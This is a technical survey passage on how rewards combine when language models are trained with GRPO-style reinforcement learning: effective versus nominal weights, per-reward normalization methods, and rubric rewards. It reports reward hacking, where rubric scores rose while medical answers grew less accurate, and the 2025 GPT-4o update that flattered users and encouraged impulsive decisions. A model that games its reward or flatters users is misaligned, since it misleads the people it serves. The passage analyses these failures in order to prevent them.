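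*Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) tracks a fixed set of easy questions during a training run on mathematics problems. Accuracy on them levelled off while the answers kept getting longer. If every answer to a question is correct, a correctness reward is constant and can't favour the longer ones. The continued growth must then come mainly from another source, such as habits the model learns on harder questions or the loss function.

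### Selection without training

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of exploiting a flawed score: changing a model's parameters, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. (The paper calls the parameters "weights", but they are unrelated to the weights of rewards.) It works through an example rather than running new experiments on language models. The example has five possible outputs, whose true reward averages 0.31 at the start.

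In one version, the score overrates two rare, poor outputs. Best-of-n first raises the true reward to about 0.68, but with n = 4,096 it nearly always picks the worse of the two, and the true reward falls to 0.10. Under exponential reweighting, which stands in for training, the true reward peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. In a second version, the score overrates a poor output that is already common, and both methods lower the true reward from the start. Selection alone can therefore produce side effects. The more damaging method depends on which outputs the score gets wrong and how strongly each method optimizes.

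The experiments of Singhal and colleagues allow a rough comparison on real models. If length and reward are normally distributed, best-of-8 sampling, which keeps the highest-reward answer of eight, increases average length by the increase from always picking the longest answer, multiplied by the correlation between length and reward. This predicts average lengths of 130 tokens on WebGPT, 228 on Stack and 98 on RLCD. With PPO, the average lengths were 230, 257 and 94 tokens.

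On RLCD, then, training lengthened answers about as much as a modest amount of selection would. On WebGPT it lengthened them much more. The figures for the longest of 8 imply a standard deviation of about 29 tokens between answers to the same prompt, so 230 tokens is 4.5 standard deviations above the original average. If lengths follow a normal curve, reaching that by always picking the longest answer would take more than 100,000 samples per prompt. Training reaches it because each update makes longer answers more common, and the next round of selection starts from the updated model's answers.

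Training also changed things other than length. In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. On WebGPT, the resulting answers averaged 118 tokens and beat the original model's in 56% of comparisons. When the longest of 8 answers from the original model was chosen instead, the answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Length alone can't explain the difference, since the answers that did better were shorter. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and so pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

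### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that led it to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

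OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept flattery down. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

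This fits the arithmetic of weighted sums well. Suppose the primary reward has a weight times spread of 1 and a correlation of −0.3 with sycophancy, while the feedback reward has a correlation of +0.6 with it. If x is the feedback reward's weight times spread, the push on sycophancy is proportional to

−0.3 + 0.6·x

The primary reward keeps sycophancy down as long as x is below 0.5. Above that, sycophancy rises, even though the primary reward and its nominal weight haven't changed. A designer could push x above 0.5 without noticing by giving a modest weight to a feedback reward with high variance.

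But a feedback reward with a small spread and a large weight would have the same effect, and so would one more strongly correlated with flattery. OpenAI published no weights, spreads or covariances, so we can't tell which of these happened, and it called its own explanation an early assessment. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases. The rollback doesn't separate the causes because it undid all the changes at once, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have traced the behaviour to one of them. The account supports the general point that adding a reward can weaken another one, but a large spread is only a plausible explanation for what happened.

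### Image generators

Reward-weighted fine-tuning follows the same covariance rule for image generators as for text. If the only reward is for drawing the requested words correctly, image quality changes only through its correlation with that reward, so a fall in quality can be explained without unequal spreads among rewards.

In *Multi-GRPO*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed such a fall with a policy-gradient method. When they rewarded only the accuracy of the text in the image, it rose, but PickScore, a learned measure of which images people prefer, dropped quickly.

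They then trained another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on three equally weighted rewards: text accuracy, text colour, and PickScore divided by 26. Their own method normalizes each reward separately and uses a branching sampler, in which several images share some of their generation steps.

| | Text accuracy | Text colour | PickScore ÷ 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.654 | 0.814 | 0.855 |
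| Plain sum of rewards | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.869 |
| Per-reward normalization and branching | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.897 |
| The same, with advantages three times as large | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.915 |

With the plain sum, PickScore hardly changed. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to mismatched variances. They don't report the variances, but the scale of the rewards makes their explanation likely. PickScore is divided by 26, so a difference of one point, about as much as their method gained in training, changes the reward by only 0.04. The difference in reward between an image with correct text and one with garbled text can be many times larger.

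In a separate comparison, branching alone raised PickScore only a little, and adding per-reward normalization raised it further. This is the sort of intervention the standard of proof requires, which makes it the strongest case here for a spread effect. The test isn't clean, though, because larger updates also improve all three rewards, as the last row of the table shows. *CANDOR* (2026) points out that the implementation of Flow-GRPO, the method Lyu and colleagues used for the plain sum, divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If their baseline kept that setting, normalizing within each group also changed how much each prompt counted.

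The side effect here was also mild. PickScore rose less than it could have, whereas with text accuracy as the only reward it fell.

### Rubrics with many criteria

For questions without a checkable answer, many developers now use rubrics, which are checklists of criteria written for one prompt. One criterion might be "advises the user to see a doctor". A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Because this can add up dozens of criteria, unequal spreads among them might seem especially dangerous.

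In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics with GRPO. Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three strong language models rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89.

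The researchers suggest that the cause was an imbalance in the nominal weights, which doesn't involve variance. Criteria that ask for something to be present in the answer (presence criteria) had 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content (absence criteria) had only 8.6%. They acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation. Their figures also allow a rough check of the alternative explanation, that the neglected absence criteria varied less. Before training, the answers met 27.6% of the presence criteria and 51.6% of the absence criteria, by weight. Yes-or-no criteria with those success rates have variances of 0.20 and 0.25, so the absence criteria may have varied more. This check is crude because it averages over prompts, and a criterion that every answer meets on one prompt and none meets on another has no variance within either prompt.

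Nominal weight doesn't explain everything either. Criteria that ask for safety disclaimers had 8.4% of the weight, almost the same as the absence criteria. The share of disclaimer criteria met rose by 34.9 percentage points, while the share of absence criteria met fell by 2.0 points. The most likely reason is that the disclaimer criteria are easier to meet, since a model can earn those points with a stock sentence, while avoiding errors requires knowledge.

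Measured spreads also give little support to the variance explanation. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from Qwen3-4B, without training it, and sorted the criteria of a medical benchmark into five groups. The average variance within a prompt was 0.16 for communication quality, 0.17 for accuracy, 0.18 for completeness, and 0.20 for both instruction following and context awareness. At equal nominal weights, weight times standard deviation would be only about 12% larger for the most variable groups than for the least variable. That difference is too small to make completeness crowd out accuracy, though the spreads could diverge during training, and individual criteria may differ more than groups do.

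*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests several explanations for a similar decline. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on the benchmark's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by physicians to assess whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help, and neither did changing the criteria's weights or the judge. A stronger KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

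The model did recover a third of the loss when the same criteria were grouped and an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. The researchers think this helped because a plain sum lets easy points make up for a missed decision. Before any training, they edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, less than a simple paraphrase changed it.

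Rescaling a reward has the same effect as changing its weight, so the failure of new weights counts against the variance explanation. However, only weights chosen to equalise the spreads would test it directly. Grouping criteria also changes the spreads, so it can't separate the effect of grouping from the effect of variance. For example, three independent criteria, each met half the time and worth one point, have a total variance of 0.75. If the answer instead gets three points for meeting all three criteria and none otherwise, the variance is 0.98.

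Rubric training does clearly show that a criterion is ignored when its score doesn't vary across the sampled answers. *RuACT* (2026) logged 122,768 combinations of prompt and criterion while training Qwen3-4B on medical questions. In 25% of them, no sampled answer met the criterion, and in 36% every answer did. About 61% of the combinations therefore had no effect on the advantages, whatever the criterion's nominal weight.

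Reweighting the criteria therefore helps little. A comparison method that gave more weight to informative criteria raised the average score on four benchmarks only from 56.5% to 57.3%. RuACT instead splits criteria that every answer meets into finer ones, so that scores vary. For criteria that no answer meets, it separately trains the model to imitate how it would write if the prompt stated them. Together, these changes raised the average to 59.1%. The model could often meet the neglected criteria. In a test on 100 of them, the untrained model met them about 1% of the time when asked normally and 91% when the prompt stated them.

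## Should every dimension be rescaled to the same variance?

Dividing each reward by its own spread before adding them removes the main reason nominal and effective weights differ. Whether designers should do this is disputed. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 equalise the spreads, others deliberately leave them unchanged, and experiments comparing the two approaches give contradictory results.

### The case for equal spreads

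MO-GRPO, the method that kept the translation models from switching languages, gives each answer the advantage

A = sum over i of (R_i − mean(R_i)) / std(R_i)

with the means and standard deviations taken over the group. Ichihara and colleagues prove that in very large groups, the correlation between this advantage and reward R_i is

(1 + Z_i) / √(K + Y)

where K is the number of rewards, Z_i is the sum of R_i's correlations with the other rewards, and Y is the sum of Z_i over all the rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, Z_i and Y are zero, and every reward has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. In the earlier example with spreads of 1 and 5, plain GRPO gave correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO gives 0.71 for both, so each reward has an effective weight of 50%.

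Ichihara and colleagues also prove that multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the order in which MO-GRPO ranks the answers. Plain GRPO lacks this property, which is useful for learned rewards because their scales mean little. A developer who replaced Skywork-Reward with ArmoRM, whose score gaps are far smaller, wouldn't have to adjust anything.

But dividing each reward by its standard deviation also cancels any weight applied beforehand, because the weight is a constant multiplier. A designer who wants correctness to count twice as much as style has to apply the weights to the normalized rewards.

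Equal spreads also don't guarantee equal influence, because correlated rewards reinforce each other, as teaching and administration did in the dean's standardized staff ratings. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* makes this objection to per-reward normalization and proposes correcting for the correlations as well. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that normalizing still weights the rewards implicitly and leaves conflicts between them unresolved. This is correct, because within one group, dividing a reward by its standard deviation and then weighting it by w is the same as giving the original reward a weight of w/sd.

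### GDPO and the argument from lost information

After summing the normalized rewards, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) subtracts the mean of the sums over the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation. This keeps the advantages from growing as designers add more rewards. Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, found that training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

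The main argument for GDPO is that GRPO loses information. Suppose a group has two answers and there are two yes-or-no rewards, and the first answer earns neither. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. GDPO, before its batch step, gives ±0.71 if the second answer earns one reward and ±1.41 if it earns both, so it reinforces an answer more strongly for earning both.

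In another example from Liu and colleagues, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, because each normalized reward is exactly the negative of the other and the two cancel. Their claim that GDPO would give non-zero advantages is therefore wrong in that case.

Whether the lost information is worth keeping is also debatable. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, describes the ability to separate two answers with the same weighted sum as a benefit of per-reward normalization. But if the weights express how much the designer cares about each reward, answers with the same weighted sum are equally good, and any difference in their advantages comes from the group's statistics.

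Liu and colleagues' experiments mostly favour GDPO. They trained three models on competition mathematics, with the correctness and length rewards described earlier, and tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, tied in one and less accurate in four. It produced fewer over-long answers in all fifteen.

The largest difference was on AIME with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where accuracy was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before training, the model scored 29.8%, so GDPO avoided most of the loss seen with GRPO but didn't improve accuracy. Some of GRPO's loss may have come late in the run, since its correctness reward began to fall after about 400 of the 500 steps.

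On tool calling, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 40.9% and 39.2%. On programming problems with two rewards, GDPO's pass rate on test cases was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher. When the researchers added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO still produced fewer over-long answers and fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile.

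### Two methods that keep the plain sum

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, take nearly the opposite view. They regard a high variance within a group as the sign of a strong learning signal and a low variance as a sign of noise. Their method, Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization, starts from the normalized rewards A_1 to A_K and weights each in proportion to its nominal weight times its spread:

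A_DVAO = (w_1·sd_1·A_1 + ... + w_K·sd_K·A_K) / (w_1·sd_1 + ... + w_K·sd_K)

Each A_k is a centred reward divided by sd_k, so multiplying it by sd_k undoes the division. What remains is

A_DVAO = (S − mean(S)) / (w_1·sd_1 + ... + w_K·sd_K)

Jiang and colleagues use this form in one of their proofs. Its numerator is the same as GRPO's, so within a group DVAO ranks the answers exactly as the plain sum does, with the same relative distances between them, and every reward has the same effective weight as in the plain sum. DVAO gives high-variance rewards more weight than GDPO does, but no more than GRPO does.

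The two methods differ only in how large the advantages are in each group. The sum of the weighted spreads is at least as large as the spread of the total, so DVAO's advantages are never larger than GRPO's. For two rewards whose weight times spread is equal and whose correlation is ρ, DVAO's advantages are √((1 + ρ)/2) times as large as GRPO's, which is 0.71 times for uncorrelated rewards and 0.32 times for a correlation of −0.8. DVAO thus takes smaller steps on prompts where the rewards conflict. That may well be useful, but if DVAO outperforms GRPO, that doesn't show that variance measures signal, because both methods weight the rewards by their variance in the same way. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that DVAO may give too much weight to a badly designed reward whose variance is mostly noise.

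CorrGRPO also keeps the centred total and changes only the denominator. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with four answers and three rewards. One reward varies far more than the others and supplies 14.2 of the total's variance of 15.6. Replacing the covariances in GRPO's denominator with correlations reduces the denominator from 3.9 to 2.3, so every advantage grows by 70%, but the high-variance reward still has an effective weight of 93%.

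DVAO and CorrGRPO behave differently when only one reward varies in a group. DVAO then reduces to GRPO and scales up even a tiny difference to full size. CorrGRPO's denominator becomes 1, so a small difference stays small, as in Dr. GRPO. A small bonus like the one that took over the household agents would therefore still be dangerous with DVAO, but probably much less so with CorrGRPO.

### One deviating answer among sixteen

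Normalizing each reward separately inflates rewards that are nearly saturated. Suppose 15 of 16 answers stay within a length limit and earn 1, while the other earns 0. The mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the over-long answer gets a normalized reward of −3.87 and the others get +0.26 each. If half the answers were too long, those would each get −1 and the rest +1.

The effect grows with group size. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the general formula for a group of ones with some zeros added. It uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives an advantage of −3.75 for a single zero in a group of 16. Wang calculates that the largest possible advantage with this standard deviation is 1.5 for a group of 4 and about 14 for a group of 200. In the ALFWorld experiments, the software treated every step of every attempt as a separate sample, so four attempts of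 50 steps formed a group of 200. This is how bonuses totaling at most 0.1 could produce advantages of 5 to 9.

To see what this does to a sum, suppose 8 of the 16 answers are correct, including the over-long one, and correctness and length have equal weights. The table shows the advantages under four rules, the last two of which are explained below. Each rule's advantages are divided by their standard deviation to make the rules comparable. On this scale, DVAO and CorrGRPO give the same numbers as the plain sum.

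| | Number of answers | Plain sum | Per-reward normalization | SAW | Saturation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 7 | +1.13 | +1.03 | +1.10 | +1.06 |
| Wrong and short | 8 | −0.88 | −0.61 | −0.97 | −0.99 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | −0.88 | −2.36 | 0.00 | +0.53 |

The plain sum gives the correct but over-long answer the same score as the wrong, short ones, since each earns one of two equally weighted rewards. With per-reward normalization, training discourages the correct answer nearly four times as strongly as a wrong one. A designer might want that if the rare violation were dangerous, but probably not if it were a few hundred extra words.

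With graded rewards, the differences that normalization inflates may be only noise. He et al. give an example with four answers and two rewards. One answer is really better than the others on a reward the model is still learning, and normalization gives that answer +1.73. The other reward is nearly saturated, but normalization turns its random fluctuations of ±0.05 into ±1.41. An answer with a lucky fluctuation then outranks the better one.

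Evidence from training with a single reward supports this concern. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. This improved both the quality and the diversity of answers with a learned reward, whose scores are noisy and often close together, but made little difference with a sparse, noise-free reward.

SAW, the method that He and colleagues propose, replaces the variance with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It weights each reward in proportion to this coefficient, calculated over the whole batch. For a yes-or-no reward that a fraction p of answers earn, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p), which is 7 at 2%, 1 at 50% and 0.14 at 98%. SAW therefore gives little weight to a reward that nearly all answers already earn. A reward that 2% of answers earn gets 49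 times the weight of one that 98% earn, even though the two have the same variance.

The coefficient depends on the mean, so adding a constant to a reward changes the coefficient even though it doesn't change which answers are better. When a reward can be negative, He et al. first subtract its lowest possible value. SAW can adjust the rewards before GRPO or the normalized rewards in GDPO, and designers can multiply its weights by their own priorities. In tool-calling tests, adding SAW raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points.

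Wang and colleagues, in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure saturation directly. Their method normalizes each reward as GDPO does, then multiplies its weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is how far the batch average has risen from the reward's minimum to its maximum, on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting γ to zero gives GDPO, and larger values shift more weight to unfinished rewards. If the whole batch looked like the group in the table, γ = 1 would multiply the weight of correctness by 1/2 and that of length by 1/16. The correct but over-long answer would have a positive advantage for any γ above 0.65.

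On mathematics, their method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5% on AIME, with one training run per configuration. They acknowledge two limits. Nothing stops a mastered reward from getting worse once its weight has fallen. And a reward may be far below its maximum because that maximum is out of reach, so the method keeps optimizing it to no purpose.

### Why do the results conflict?

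The table compares accuracy after training with the plain sum and with GDPO. Each figure is either the average the researchers reported or the average of their benchmark results, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task and source | Parameters | Before training | Plain sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Liu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% |
| | 4 billion | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% |
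| | 7 billion | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, Jiang and colleagues | 4 billion | 25.8% | 39.0% | 13.4% |
| | 8 billion | 33.3% | 46.3% | 14.7% |
| Tool calling, Jiang and colleagues | 3 billion | 36.1% | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| | 7 billion | 47.8% | 58.4% | 60.1% |
| Tool calling, He and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 31.3% | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| | 3 billion | 34.6% | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Programming, Hu and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
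| | 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| | 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| | 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% |

Most of the differences are small. Outside Jiang and colleagues' mathematics runs, GDPO was between 0.7 points worse and 3.2 points better. In those mathematics runs, GDPO made both models much worse than before training. The larger model kept every AIME 2025 answer within the length limit but got none right.

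Jiang and colleagues used the same two rewards, 4,000-token limit, 16 answers per prompt and 500 training steps as Liu and colleagues. One difference is that Liu and colleagues' models initially exceeded the limit in 33% to 63% of their answers, so they had a lot to learn from the length reward. Jiang and colleagues' models already kept 90% and 94% of their answers within the limit. Their length reward was therefore nearly saturated from the first step, and normalization inflates it most when it is nearly saturated.

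The tool-calling runs also fit this explanation. Jiang and colleagues' models rarely or never used the required format before training, so the format reward was far from saturated. In these runs, GDPO gave higher accuracy than the plain sum.

But inflation can't be the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues also tested per-reward normalization without GDPO's batch step. It inflates the length reward just as much, yet the models scored 38.8% and 45.4% on mathematics, almost the same as with the plain sum.

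The batch step seems too weak to explain the rest. Each group's advantages already average zero, so the step only multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same number. That number grows as more groups become uniform, and equals √(B/M) for a single reward that varies in M out of B groups. *PAPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a yes-or-no reward and found that the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, which would have raised the multiplier from 1.3 to 1.8. Jiang and colleagues also used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which cancels much of any change in overall scale.

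In their tool-calling runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, the batch step seemed to have the opposite effect. GDPO scored 60.1%, while the version without the batch step scored 44.3%, lower than the untrained model. Jiang and colleagues report a single checkpoint per method, so unstable runs or a difference in implementation may explain the result. Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs also used dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose answers all get the same reward, and Jiang and colleagues don't mention using it. Until someone repeats the comparison with several seeds, the 13.4% is a reason for caution about nearly saturated rewards, but it doesn't establish how GDPO usually performs.

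Hu and colleagues' results may be close together for a different reason. Their rewards form a chain in which a program can't compile unless its syntax is valid, can't run unless it compiles, and can't pass the tests unless it runs. When rewards rise and fall together, changing their relative weights makes little difference, as with the indicators in the Human Development Index.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes another failure, in an agent that answers questions by searching. Its five rewards covered correctness, use of evidence, cost, redundancy and unnecessary actions. Verma normalized each separately in four successive versions, and none matched an earlier version that used a single combined score in which the other rewards depended on correctness. Verma attributes this to a diluted correctness signal and correlations among the rewards. This is weak evidence against normalization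 in general, since one run was unstable, another ran out of memory, and the versions differed in several ways.

### Equal say

Moral philosophers have debated a similar problem. Someone unsure which moral theory is right might want to take several into account, but the theories score actions on scales with no common unit. In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend variance voting, which rescales every theory's scores to the same variance, multiplies them by the probability that the theory is right, and adds them up. They argue that this is the most plausible way to give each theory "equal say".

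Equal variance is appealing geometrically because it puts every theory at the same distance from indifference. If we list a theory's scores for all the options and subtract their mean, we get a vector whose length is proportional to the standard deviation. Indifference is the vector of length zero, which belongs to a theory that scores every option equally. Ichihara and colleagues' 1/√K result shows that equal variance also gives the total the same correlation with each theory, if the theories are uncorrelated and equally probable.

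An alternative is to give every theory the same range between its best and worst scores. A theory that scores one option very low and the rest almost equally would then have little influence on most choices. The same choice between equal ranges and equal variances arises in training on yes-or-no rewards. These rewards all run from 0 to 1, so an equally weighted sum gives them equal ranges, while GDPO gives them equal variances. The over-long answer in the group of sixteen shows how much this choice can matter.

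Safety can still count for more than style after both are rescaled to the same variance. A designer can then give safety a weight of 0.9 and style a weight of 0.1, just as variance voting multiplies each theory by its probability. Equal variance is only a starting point that gives the weights a consistent meaning.

Rescaling every reward to the same variance equalises their contributions only within a group. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that under idealised GDPO, a reward's total contribution to the squared advantages in a batch is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. If correctness varies in 40% of the groups and safety in 10%, correctness contributes four times as much, although their variances are equal wherever both vary. The paper proposes weights based on this share, to make sparse rewards count for more. But a format reward that 99% of answers already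 earn also varies in few groups, so this rule would raise its weight, whereas the saturation-aware rule would lower it.

The objection is harder to answer when the stakes differ between prompts. Suppose that on a request for a recipe, half of the answers have a safety score of 0.98 and half 0.99, while on a request about explosives, half score 0 and half score 1. In both groups the two scores are two standard deviations apart, so after normalization a loss of 0.01 on the recipe counts as much as a loss of 1 on the explosives. Raising the weight of safety doesn't help, because it multiplies both losses by the same factor.

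Philosophers use variance voting because they have no common unit for comparing moral theories. The designer of a safety score, however, often knows that a difference of 0.01 is trivial and a difference of 1 is not. Equal variance makes more sense for a learned reward whose scale came from how consistently the raters agreed. Even then, the designer can divide each reward by a single constant estimated over many prompts, as Ichihara and colleagues did in one of their translation runs. This puts the rewards on a common scale while still letting the explosives prompt count a hundred times as much as the recipe prompt.

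## How can the weights be measured and made to hold?

A training run already computes every reward for every answer, so measuring the effective weights requires little more than storing each reward separately instead of only the total. If the effective weights differ from the intended ones, adjusting the nominal weights may be enough. If the rewards conflict, or one of them is too easy or faulty, the designer has to change more than the weights.

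### Measuring effective weights

A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Before training, sample 8 or 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts and store every reward for every answer.
2. For each prompt, calculate the variance of the total score S and each reward's effective weight, w·Cov(r, S)/Var(S).
3. Combine the results across prompts in the same way as the training method combines groups.
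4. Compare them with the intended shares and adjust the nominal weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 during training, using the answers that the run has just produced.

The calculation has to be done within each prompt, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. Hard questions tend to get longer answers and more wrong ones, so brevity and correctness can look correlated across a dataset even if they are unrelated among answers to the same question. The answers to a single prompt give only a very rough estimate, though. With eight answers, the sample correlation between two unrelated rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.38. Averaging over 200 prompts reduces this to about 0.03.

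GRPO rescales the rewards in every group to the same spread, so the developer should average the effective weights over all the prompts on which S varies. Dr. GRPO doesn't rescale, so the developer should instead add up w·Cov(r, S) over the prompts and divide by the sum of the variances of S. The two calculations can give very different results. Suppose that on one prompt only correctness varies and gives S a variance of 0.25, while on another only a small brevity bonus varies and gives S a variance of 0.0001. Brevity then has an effective weight of 50% under GRPO and 0.04% under Dr. GRPO.

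*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes a setting in TRL, an open-source training library, that normalizes each reward before applying the weights. When that setting is on, the calculation has to use the normalized rewards.

If a judge's scores are noisy, the developer can have the judge score each answer twice, using the first score in S and the second in the covariance. Random error in the first score doesn't repeat in the second, so this covariance leaves it out.

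### From intended shares to nominal weights

If the rewards are uncorrelated, a reward's effective weight is proportional to (w·sd)². Solving for the nominal weight gives

w proportional to √(intended share) / sd

In the earlier example, helpfulness had a spread of 0.5 and length a spread of 3. For variance shares of 80% and 20%, the weights must be in the ratio of √0.8/0.5 to √0.2/3, or 1.79 to 0.15. Scaled to add up to one, they are 0.92 and 0.08. Best-of-16 would then lengthen the answers by about 240 words instead of 440. (If one of the rewards were noisy, the breeders' Smith–Hazel index would be a better guide.)

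With correlated rewards there is no such simple formula, but positive weights that produce the intended shares always exist, provided that no reward is constant or an exact combination of the others. They are the weights that minimise

½·Var(S) − (sum of share_i·log w_i)

because setting the derivative with respect to w_i to zero gives w_i·Cov(r_i, S) = share_i. The next table shows the weights that give helpfulness 80% and length 20% at three correlations, with the resulting gains from best-of-16 in units of each reward's own spread.

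| Correlation | Weight of helpfulness | Weight of length | Helpfulness gain | Length gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 | +1.58 | +0.79 |
| −0.3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | +1.42 | +0.57 |
| −0.8 | 0.87 | 0.13 | +0.86 | +0.24 |

The shares come out right in every row, but the gains shrink. For normally distributed rewards, the two gains g1 and g2 always satisfy

g1² − 2ρ·g1·g2 + g2² = M_n²·(1 − ρ²)

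whatever the weights are. At a correlation of −0.8, best-of-16 can't raise both rewards by more than 0.56 standard deviations. A designer who needs a full standard deviation of helpfulness can get less than 0.1 of length with it. No weights will satisfy someone who wants more of both. The only ways out are stronger selection, different rewards, or a model whose answers don't force the same trade-off.

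Conflict between rewards also makes GRPO's updates noisier. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that negative covariance can push the shared denominator towards zero and turn noise into large advantages. If two rewards have equal weighted spreads, a correlation of −0.8 makes the total's standard deviation 2.2 times smaller than zero correlation would, so GRPO magnifies the remaining differences 2.2 times as much. Var(S) is therefore worth logging as well.

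If a reward's effective weight falls during training because almost every answer earns it, the developer can leave the weight alone. Resetting the weights at every step to hold the shares fixed would inflate such a reward, as other forms of per-reward normalization do.

| What the log shows | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A reward dominates because its spread is large | Scale | New weights, or ranks |
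| One reward quickly reaches its maximum while a more important one falls | Ease | Conditioning |
| A reward with a positive weight has a negative covariance with the total | Correlation | Thresholds, or flattening |
| The rewards rise but an outside check of quality gets worse | Faulty reward | A repaired reward; thresholds or flattening to limit the damage |

### Conditioning an easy reward on a hard one

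Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, changed the length reward in their mathematics experiment so that only correct answers could earn it. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with both rewards weighted at 1.

| | Accuracy, average of five tests | Over-long answers, average of five tests | Accuracy on AIME | Over-long answers on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.0% | 54.2% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
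| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 68.3% | 0.9% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned | 68.3% | 10.7% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 68.9% | 0.2% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned | 70.3% | 4.9% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, conditioning turned a loss of accuracy on AIME into a small gain over the untrained model, but it also raised the share of over-long answers there from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, conditioning increased over-long answers by more and didn't change average accuracy.

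The covariance rule explains why the extra length appeared mainly on the hardest test. If a fraction p of the answers to a problem are correct, and correctness doesn't depend on length, conditioning the length reward on correctness multiplies the push towards short answers by p. The push is therefore a twentieth of its usual strength on a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, and zero on one that it never solves. The ordinary reward still favours short answers when every answer in the group is wrong.

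Conditioning also changes what the weight means. With an ordinary length reward of weight w, a long answer has a higher expected reward than a short one only if the extra length raises the chance of being correct by more than w. With the conditioned reward, the long answer must be more than 1 + w times as likely to be correct. At a weight of 1, an increase from 10% to 25% is enough. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues. As they lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of over-long answers rose steadily with the conditioned reward, but barely changed with the ordinary one until the last step.

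The method addresses the problem that some rewards are easier to earn than others. It also protects correct answers, much as Yan and colleagues did by using validity to set the sign of the advantage. But it works only if the model sometimes earns the hard reward. For example, if the checker could only parse correctly formatted answers, a format reward conditioned on correctness would provide no training signal at the start of a run. Any errors in the hard reward would also affect both rewards.

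### Thresholds in place of weights

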